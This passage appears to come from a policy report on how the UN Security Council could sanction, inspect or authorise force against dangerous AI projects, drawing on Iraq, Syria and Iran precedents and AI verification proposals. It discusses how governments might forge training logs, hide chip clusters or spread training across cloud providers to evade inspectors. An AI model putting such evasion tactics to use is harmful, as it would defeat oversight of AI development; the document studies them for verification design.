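The Dublin subsidiary could ask the General Court to annul the EU's freeze. The judges would require evidence for at least one of the reasons given for it. If the company contested the UN committee's summary, the summary alone would not be enough, as Kadi's case shows.

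The broker would probably lose, because a single well-documented sale could justify its listing. The result for the laboratory would depend on whether the proposing state shared its evidence with the EU. Since 2015 the General Court has had a procedure for reading secret evidence without showing it to the other side, but an intelligence agency might still refuse to send the court its files. Companies do win such cases. In 2013 the General Court annulled the EU's own listing of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, partly for lack of evidence, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2016.

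A victory would end the freeze only within the EU, and the EU could list the laboratory again with better evidence. It would also come late. Kadi waited almost four years for his first judgment, while the training run in this example takes 90 days. The courts would therefore do little to stop the Council from acting quickly against a dangerous project, or to protect an innocent laboratory, which could lose its staff and customers long before a judge saw the evidence.

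The Council could reduce that risk by making each AI listing lapse after 90 days unless an independent reviewer with technical staff confirmed that the evidence met the criterion. Governments that dislike the Ombudsperson would resist giving anyone this power. But the rule would give European judges a good reason to trust the list, and it would force the proposing state to produce its evidence while it was still relevant.

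### Companies based in a permanent member

Any of the fifteen members can block a listing in the committee. If an elected member objects, supporters can take the proposal to the full Council and pass it with nine votes. A permanent member that objects can also veto it there.

China used this position for years to prevent the listing of Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group that the committee had listed in 2001. China gave way in May 2019, after the group claimed a bombing that killed 40 Indian police officers and the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have forced China to defend its objection in public. China was shielding Azhar, a foreigner, as a favour to Pakistan. It would have much stronger reasons to protect a leading Chinese AI company, as the United States would to protect an American one.

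Permanent members sometimes let the UN list companies on their own territory. In 2002 a UN sanctions committee listed two Islamic charities based in Illinois that the US government had already sanctioned. In March 2018 the North Korea sanctions committee listed 21 shipping and trading companies, including several in mainland China and Hong Kong. These organisations were small, and listing them did their governments little harm. China or the US might likewise allow the listing of a chip broker in Shenzhen or Delaware if it found the broker embarrassing.

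Most frontier AI developers are based in the United States or China, so the committee could list them only if their own governments agreed. Those governments would seldom need the UN to stop one of these companies.

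## Compulsory inspection of AI facilities: the Iraq model

If a government refused to let anyone check what an AI laboratory's computers were doing, the Security Council could order it to admit inspectors. Freezing the laboratory's bank accounts would not provide that information. The Council gave Iraq such an order in 1991, and UN inspectors worked there for a total of about eight years, with a four-year gap from December 1998.

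### What resolution 687 ordered

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council embargoed almost all Iraqi trade within days, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February. On 3 April 1991, the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687*. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq accepted the terms three days later.

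Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to build a nuclear weapon. The order also covered the laboratories and factories used to develop and make the weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, and supervise the destruction of what it found. The IAEA would do the same for nuclear work. Inspectors would then monitor Iraq's industry, with no end date, to make sure it did not restart its weapons programmes.

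Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed and approved a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion. This gave Iraq a strong reason to comply, but any permanent member could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that compliance on weapons would not be enough to lift sanctions. Iraq seems to have concluded that it would get no relief however well it cooperated, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the body that replaced UNSCOM. An AI resolution should state which steps end the embargo and who certifies them, so that one government cannot add conditions later.

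### The inspectors' rights and Iraq's obstruction

In May 1991 Iraq and the UN exchanged letters giving inspectors powers that few governments have ever accepted. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records, interview people, photograph sites from the air, and take samples out of the country for analysis. They could also use their own radios and satellite links.

Iraq began to resist within weeks. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors approached trucks carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In August the Council demanded full disclosure and "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" in *Security Council resolution 707* (1991). The following month inspectors found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. Iraq let them leave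 with the documents after the Council threatened enforcement, according to the UN's chronology of the inspections.

Iraq could often achieve its aims by delay alone. In July 1992 it kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks, and the evidence suggested that officials had removed material in the meantime. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. Iraq also refused for more than two years to accept the long-term monitoring plan that the Council had approved in October 1991.

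The Council had told Iraq to pay for UNSCOM's work, but until late 1996 it had no reliable way to collect the money. UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations, spent close to $120 million in its first five years, and warned in October 1996 that it would have to start closing down in January. Governments lent it most of its experts. An AI inspectorate would also need to borrow specialists, but many of the best work for the companies it would inspect or for their competitors.

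### What UNSCOM and the IAEA found

By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it, according to UNSCOM (1998). The IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material by early 1994 and demolished the main buildings of the weapons programme.

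Iraq had declared much, but not all, of this material. In March 1992 it admitted that it had withheld a second stock of weapons, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) counts 85 operational missiles in the hidden stock, against 48 that Iraq had declared. The secret destruction broke resolution 687. It also did Iraq lasting harm, because no inspector had watched and few records survived, so Iraq could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

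Inspectors at first missed Iraq's biological weapons programme, which was their worst failure, but later uncovered it in one of their best pieces of detective work. Iraq disguised its main production plant, Al-Hakam, as a factory for animal feed and biological pesticide, and greatly expanded it between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were working in the country. UNSCOM raised its suspicions with the Council in December 1994. On 1 July 1995, faced with the evidence, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied putting the agents into weapons.

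Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm. The UN (1995) reported that some of UNSCOM's earlier assessments needed revision. Iraq had conceded the existence of the biological programme before Kamel left, although people often credit him with exposing it. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam in 1996.

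Al-Hakam is the closest parallel to a suspicious data centre. Inspectors had the right to enter it, but most of what they saw there could be explained by a legitimate product. They made progress by comparing Iraq's account with outside evidence, including records of how much nutrient for growing bacteria Iraq had imported.

### Spying and the breakdown of 1998

Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. UNSCOM withdrew on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

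Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons and also protected Saddam Hussein. American officials gave UNSCOM the intelligence about weapons and kept the rest, some of which reportedly helped them choose targets for the December bombing, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

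A more damaging report appeared in March. American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used them to listen to Iraqi military communications. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing of it. The reports came too late to cause the breakdown, but they made it very hard for UNSCOM to return.

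### UNMOVIC and resolution 1441

In resolution 1284 of December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq refused to let the new body in for almost three years.

UNMOVIC used the time to fix UNSCOM's weaknesses. It hired most of its inspectors as UN staff, who owed loyalty to the organisation rather than to a government, and trained them before they went to Iraq. It bought most of its own equipment. Governments could give it intelligence through a single office, but it would not share intelligence in return.

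On 8 November 2002, with American troops gathering in the region, all fifteen Security Council members voted for resolution 1441. The resolution set clear terms for inspection (UN, 2002), though lawyers still dispute whether it allowed the war that followed. Iraq had 30 days to make a complete declaration, including on work it said was civilian. Inspectors could enter presidential palaces on the same terms as other sites and stop all movement around a site before a search. They could also demand the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes, interview them in private, and take them and their families abroad for the interviews.

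Inspections resumed 19 days later. By the time the teams left on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The UN (2003) reported that UNMOVIC gave no notice of its inspections and got in promptly almost everywhere, and that its inspectors saw no convincing sign that Iraq knew they were coming. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and found a few empty chemical warheads. The IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. Interviews were the least successful part of the inspections, as UNMOVIC asked to see 54 scientists in private and saw only 14.

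Large quantities of old weapons material remained unaccounted for, including about 1.6 tonnes of the nerve agent VX, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported that Blix told the Council in June that this did not justify concluding that the material existed. The American and British governments had concluded that it existed before they invaded.

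### What the invaders found

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching the country and questioning captured officials. In *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters (Iraq Survey Group, 2004), it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its hidden chemical weapons the same year and not resumed making them. It judged that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme by 1996. Saddam Hussein had made ending sanctions his priority and had wanted to rebuild the programmes afterwards.

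The inspections worked much better than most governments believed in 2003. The inspectors missed little of military importance, and fear of discovery helped make Iraq destroy what it was hiding. The embargo and the nearby American and British bombers also helped deter cheating. The inspectors did miss some small things, such as the purpose of the undeclared laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service ran from 1991 to 2003 to test poisons.

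If the Council orders a government to delete a dangerous model, it should forbid the deletion until inspectors are present. Otherwise the government will face the same impossible demand for proof that Iraq did. The Council should also decide in advance how much uncertainty it will tolerate, because inspectors can rarely show that something does not exist.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them, and on 27 September the Council unanimously made the plan binding in resolution 2118. For the disarmament itself, the Council used the word "decides" and recalled members' duties under Article 25, without invoking Chapter VII. It said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply, but that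 would need another vote.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by sea in June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. The threat of inspection alone would not have achieved that so quickly. But Syria had not declared everything. A joint inquiry by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry that November. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons, several times the number Assad had declared.

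Inspectors in Syria had a formal right to visit any site, much as they did in Iraq. But Iraq stayed under embargo when its government lied, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council protected Syria. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could open a third country's data centres to inspection in the same way, and would probably work well for whatever that country chose to declare.

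### What inspectors would check at a data centre

Suppose the Council has ordered the middle power from the earlier example, which has a secret data centre and 60,000 advanced chips, to admit inspectors under terms like those of resolution 1441.

Inspectors would start with the chips, because these are the nearest thing in AI to nuclear material. They could record serial numbers and compare them with the manufacturer's sales records. If traders had delivered 60,000 chips and the building held 52,000, the government would have to explain the missing 8,000. Inspectors could then seal the racks and install cameras, as they did at Iraqi factories.

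Electricity meters would show how hard the chips in a data centre were working and for how long, so they would reveal activity at a site that the government claimed was idle. They would be poor evidence of what the chips were being used for. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find clues to a facility's purpose outside the building. In December 2002 the IAEA (2003) tested Iraq's main rivers and detected traces of isotopes that hospitals were using legally. A training run releases nothing comparable into the environment.

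Inspectors would need the training logs to learn what the chips were used for. A government could forge these logs, but *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a way to catch forgeries. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and records the data it has used. Inspectors randomly pick a stretch of training between two saved copies, rerun it on chips they trust, and check whether they get nearly the same weights. They also add up the computing recorded in all the logs. If the chips could have done twice as much in the same period, half of their work is missing from the record. The method requires access to the developer's most valuable data, and nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model against a government determined to cheat.

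Inspectors could also test the finished model for dangerous abilities. They would have to confirm it was the right one, for instance by checking that its weights match the last copy in the verified log.

Staff may be inspectors' best source of information. A frontier project needs hundreds of skilled people, and some of them will know about any second site or deleted log. Iraq's record on interviews suggests that a right to question staff in private achieves little unless they and their families can leave the country safely.

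Inspectors need to arrive before the evidence disappears. An engineer can erase a log or send a model abroad much faster than the hours Iraqi officials needed to empty a filing room, so a three-week dispute over entry would defeat the inspection. The Council should therefore order the government to preserve all records from the moment the resolution is adopted, and let inspectors cut the site's outside network links as soon as they arrive. Even with these measures, someone may send a copy of the model elsewhere before the inspectors get there.

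### What the research says inspectors could detect

In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined ten methods for finding secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers, need no permission. Others depend on access to buildings or on chips that report their own location or use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues were fairly hopeful that states could eventually combine security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But they warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

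Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for the United States and China to lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored building. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips until better devices are ready.

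*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and too large to keep secret. The paper is right about the size of today's largest projects, but its claim about civilian AI is much weaker, because companies train frontier models on the same kinds of chips, and often in the same buildings, that they use to serve customers. Inspectors could try to distinguish training a model from running one, but modern training makes this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting many tasks and learning from the results, so the chips spend much of their time running the model.

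### Large, small and rented computing

Size greatly affects what inspectors can find. The table is based on the assumption that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Number of H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
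| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but in a single night it could break the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Occasional visits, like most of those in Iraq, would therefore be no use there. Inspectors would have to stay on site or leave equipment that continuously measured the chips' work.

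A cluster of 1,000 chips would fit in part of an ordinary office building, so satellites would probably not pick it out. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and luck. The cluster could not train a model with 10^26 operations in any useful time, but it could perform 10^24 in a month, and developers can do more with that amount as training methods improve. A developer could also use it to train a model with public weights further for a dangerous task, which needs far less computing than starting from nothing.

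A government that rents its computing may have no site to inspect. The evidence would be in the billing records of cloud companies in other countries, so the Council would have to oblige every state, not just the target, to open those records. Training can also be split among several providers, though this makes it slower and more awkward. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about a seventeenth of the 10^24 limit.

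An inspection order modelled on the one for Iraq would therefore suit a large project in a known country, but it would be a poor way to look for a small one, as it was with the poison laboratories.

### Trade secrets and espionage

A government that refused inspectors on grounds of espionage would have a good argument. Iraq's secrets were useful mostly to its enemies' armed forces, but an AI developer's secrets are also worth billions of dollars to its competitors, and an inspector could carry the model weights out on a pocket-sized drive. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information as a drawback of their own proposal.

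Copying Resolution 1441 would make this worse, because it let inspectors take any document out of Iraq and barred Iraqi officials from searching the inspectors or their bags. For AI, guards should instead check everyone leaving the site for storage devices, and the weights and training data should stay there. Inspectors could run their tests on a computer that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. They would take away only the results, such as whether a log matched or a model passed a test.

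UNMOVIC's rules on staff and intelligence would also help, though they would not satisfy everyone. The inspectorate would probably need American and Chinese experts, and a third country under inspection would suspect them whatever their contracts said. That country would also fear that inspection reports could help an air force bomb its data centres, since a thorough report describes their power supply and cooling. The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 makes that fear reasonable.

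### Could the conditions for Iraq recur?

Iraq let inspectors in because it had just lost a war and needed a ceasefire. The Council could hardly plan on a similar defeat to get inspectors into AI facilities. A government might accept inspection to avoid a war, as Syria did in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, but it would still have its army and territory, and more opportunity to cheat than a defeated state.

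An embargo is easier to repeat. A middle power with an AI programme would depend on buying chips, as Iraq depended on selling oil. An embargo on chips alone would harm ordinary people much less than the one on Iraq, which contributed to severe hardship, so governments might keep it longer. Iraq also shows how such pressure fades. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein's government had earned about 11 billion dollars outside the UN's controls by 2003, with help from companies and officials in neighbouring countries.

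Agreement among the permanent members was the hardest condition to maintain even then. All five voted for resolution 687. By early 1999, Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring, while the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first. Iraq exploited the split. The five might agree again to impose inspections on a middle power that none of them protected, particularly if its AI project had already caused harm abroad.

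None of these conditions could be imposed on the United States or China. Both governments would have to choose to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, probably at the same time and on the same terms. The Council would then make binding a deal that others had already reached, as it did over Syria.

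## Enforcing an AI treaty and authorising force

If the United States, China and other governments agreed to limit AI by treaty, the treaty's own inspectors would probably do most of the checking, and the Security Council would matter when they found a serious violation. A treaty body can suspend a member's voting rights or withdraw technical help, but only the Council can authorise an attack or order every state to impose sanctions. The main weapons treaties therefore include a way to refer violations to the Council, though none of them can make it act.

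### Referral under the weapons treaties

The IAEA has the most detailed procedure. Under Article XII.C of its statute, inspectors must report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must tell the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains. A separate article requires the IAEA to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence.

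Despite this mandatory wording, governments on the Board decide whether non-compliance has occurred, and they have no deadline. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. By June 2022 there had been only six cases of non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

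Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The OPCW's 41-state executive council can do so directly if the case is urgent. The executive council decides by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block a referral. Member states can also impose penalties themselves. In April 2021, after years of vetoes had protected Syria in the Security Council, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

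The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Any party may complain directly to the Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. In October 2022, Russia became the first to use this procedure when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme. Its draft resolution for an inquiry received two votes, its own and China's. A government making an accusation under an AI treaty without inspectors would have the same difficulty winning support, because it could offer only its own evidence.

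### From finding to sanctions: Iran

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, but the Board delayed action while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in enrichment. Iran resumed part of the suspended work in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association, it also found that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board could have reported Iran to the Council on either ground that day, but it postponed the report.

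At a dinner in London on 30 January 2006, the permanent members and Germany agreed that the Board should report Iran to the Council and that the Council should wait until March before acting. The Board voted for the report five days later, by 27 to 3, with Russia and China in favour. The Council issued a presidential statement in March, made its demand binding in July and imposed sanctions in December, 15 months after the finding. Iran still did not comply with most of what the Council required between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

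The Board was just as slow the next time. On 12 June 2025 it again found that Iran was in non-compliance and that the case raised questions for the Council, according to the UK government (2025). But reporting the breach required a separate resolution, which the Board did not adopt until September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). This time Russia and China voted against. When the Council met on the matter on 27 October, Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

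The Council can also receive a referral and take no action. In 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria over a building that the agency thought was very likely a nuclear reactor and that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Council members discussed the report once and adopted nothing.

Fifteen months would be far too long for AI, since developers release several generations of models in that time. An AI treaty could avoid most of this delay by letting the chief inspector report directly to the Council within days, without a vote by member governments. The Council could then put the report on its agenda without a veto, though any further action would still depend on the permanent members.

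### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Some proposals for governing AI would need a great deal of enforcement. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one international project a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which implies that somebody would stop everyone else from developing it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, sets out in much more detail who would enforce the ban and how.

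An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus. A government that suspected a violation would notify the accused state, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and inspectors would have to gain access within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

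These actions include sabotaging AI development by cyberattack, and seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Any party with "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence may take them against any state, including one outside the treaty, without waiting for a recommendation. Scher and colleagues say force should be a last resort and must be proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the executive council reviews the attack afterwards.

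The draft gives the Security Council very little to do. Its examples of steps that should normally come before an attack are sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Council, but a government can skip them all in an emergency.

Speed is the best argument for this design. A government that discovered an illegal training run weeks before it finished could not wait for a process like the one on Iran. But the treaty's procedure would restrain the United States and China least, because only they would have a veto, much like the one the five permanent members have in the Security Council. Either could block a finding that it had broken the rules or that its attack on someone else was unjustified.

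The draft also has a serious legal gap. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states from using force against each other, and a treaty cannot remove that protection from a state that never joined it. Even for members, lawyers would dispute whether a government can consent in advance to being bombed, and whether it could later withdraw that consent. Under the draft, a state that leaves must give up its large chip clusters and remains open to attack if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Chapter VII itself and the UN sanctions imposed on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in both cases the authority belongs to the Security Council, not to individual states. Council authorisation would usually be the only sound legal basis for attacking a state outside the treaty.

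### Would states need much enforcing?

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement on superintelligence would need little enforcement. They were partly answering the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Katzke and Futerman think that states deciding whether to race for superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back provided the other did too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They think states would prefer to hold back because a race could lead to war, a loss of control or the end of democracy in the country that won.

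They illustrate this with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspectors would not have to be close to perfect.

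The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If the expected payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a government would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too. If the payoff were above 10, it would race however much it trusted its rival. A leader who believed that the country's engineers could control a superintelligence might well put the value that high. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government rationally races because it fears a rival's superintelligence more than losing control of its own.

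The argument gives good reason to expect that the United States and China could keep an agreement once both feared a race. It applies much less to a third government that doubted the danger, or to a company that hid its work. It also still depends on force, since Katzke and Futerman suggest that the fear of conflict with rivals "may be enforcement enough".

### How the Council authorises force

Under the Charter, the Council was supposed to have troops at its disposal. Article 43 called for members to sign agreements setting out the forces they would provide. The permanent members could not agree on the size and location of those forces. The talks had failed by 1948, and no state has ever signed such an agreement.

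The Council has instead authorised willing states to use force. Resolution 678 of 29 November 1990 allowed states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means" to make Iraq leave Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. Iraq had until 15 January 1991 to comply. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The resolution cited Chapter VII but not Article 42. American-led forces began bombing on 17 January.

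"All necessary means" has been the usual phrase for authorising force ever since. Such an authorisation does not oblige any state to fight, and the governments that do fight choose the commanders and targets. If the Council authorised an attack on a data centre, it would in practice rely on the few air forces able to carry it out and on their intelligence about what was inside.

Resolution 678 had a starting date but no end date. Twelve years later, that omission became the basis for a war.

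### The dispute over Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain justified their invasion of Iraq in March 2003 under the Council's 1990 permission to use force, in resolution 678, and did not claim a new one. They argued that the ceasefire in resolution 687 had only suspended this permission, on condition that Iraq disarm. In resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq did not fully comply, which they said revived the permission. Earlier practice gave their argument some support. After Western air strikes on Iraq in January 1993, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that the raids had a mandate under resolution 678.

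Opponents replied that the Council had authorised force to free Kuwait, which had already been done. In resolution 687 the Council had also reserved for itself any further steps needed to carry out the ceasefire. Under resolution 1441, the Council would meet to "consider the situation" if inspectors reported obstruction, which would have been pointless if states could already attack. Both sides could quote the speech that the American ambassador, John Negroponte, gave when the Council adopted resolution 1441. He said that it contained no "hidden triggers", but also that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions.

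Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised privately on 7 March that there was a reasonable case for revival, but that a new resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later, Britain and the United States stopped seeking one because they lacked the votes, and Goldsmith told Parliament without qualification that the war would be lawful.

The opponents had the better argument. If permission to use force could revive whenever a few states judged that the target had misbehaved, the Council could never be sure that it had ended a war. France, Russia and China had voted for resolution 1441 on the understanding that force would need another Council decision. Governments that remember this would check any resolution on AI for wording that could later be read as authorising force.

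A tightly written authorisation could meet much of their concern:

> "*Authorises* Member States that have notified the Secretary-General to use all necessary measures to disable the AI chips at the site in Annex A, if the chief inspector reports after 1 March that the prohibited training has continued, and *decides* that this authorisation expires on 1 June and that nothing in any earlier resolution authorises force against the site."

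The clause names one building and one purpose, and it lets someone other than the attacker judge whether there has been a breach. Its weakness is that a technical official's report could start a war. The Council could require a second vote instead, but a permanent member could then veto the attack even after the target had ignored every warning.

### Attacking without the Council

A state that attacks without the Council's permission usually relies on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Council.

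Many governments accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. They often cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In 2004 a UN panel of senior officials similarly accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Council.

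Israel tested that limit on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly completed nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radioactive material. Twelve days later, in resolution 487, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and that the attack threatened the whole system of nuclear inspections, but it imposed no penalty.

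After the raid, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme and moved it into secret uranium enrichment, partly with calutrons that UN inspectors discovered in 1991. A government that lost a large data centre to an air raid might likewise replace it with smaller, better hidden ones.

Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's finding, and the United States joined nine days later. Both said they had acted in self-defence. Few independent lawyers thought an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. The Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution.

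On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Iran fired on American bases and on targets across the Gulf. In resolution 2817 the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes (Middle East Eye, *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf*, 2026). A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). After another exchange of fire in late June, Iran called its strikes "defensive measures" against American bases, Russia supported its right to self-defence and the United States rejected the claim. Bahrain, which Iran had hit with hundreds of missiles and drones, said it was not a party to any conflict (United Nations, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers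 Urge, as Security Council Meets*, 2026).

The law has probably not changed since 1981. The United States could have vetoed any condemnation of its own attack, so the Council's silence does not show that it approved. But a government considering bombing a foreign AI project would notice that the Council condemned Israel in 1981 but condemned nobody for the first strikes in 2025 or 2026. It should also notice the effect on inspections. The IAEA still had no access to key Iranian sites in October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

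### Sabotage of rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb data centres. Because every government knows this, they argue, none will make a reckless bid for superintelligence. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

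The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important respect. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone would recognise, whereas a government sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to attack first, based on its own estimate of how dangerous an unfinished model would become. Sabotage would be useless if it came too late, so the government would have reason to strike early and on thin evidence. Its rival would have reason to hide and disperse its chips, which would make the evidence even thinner.

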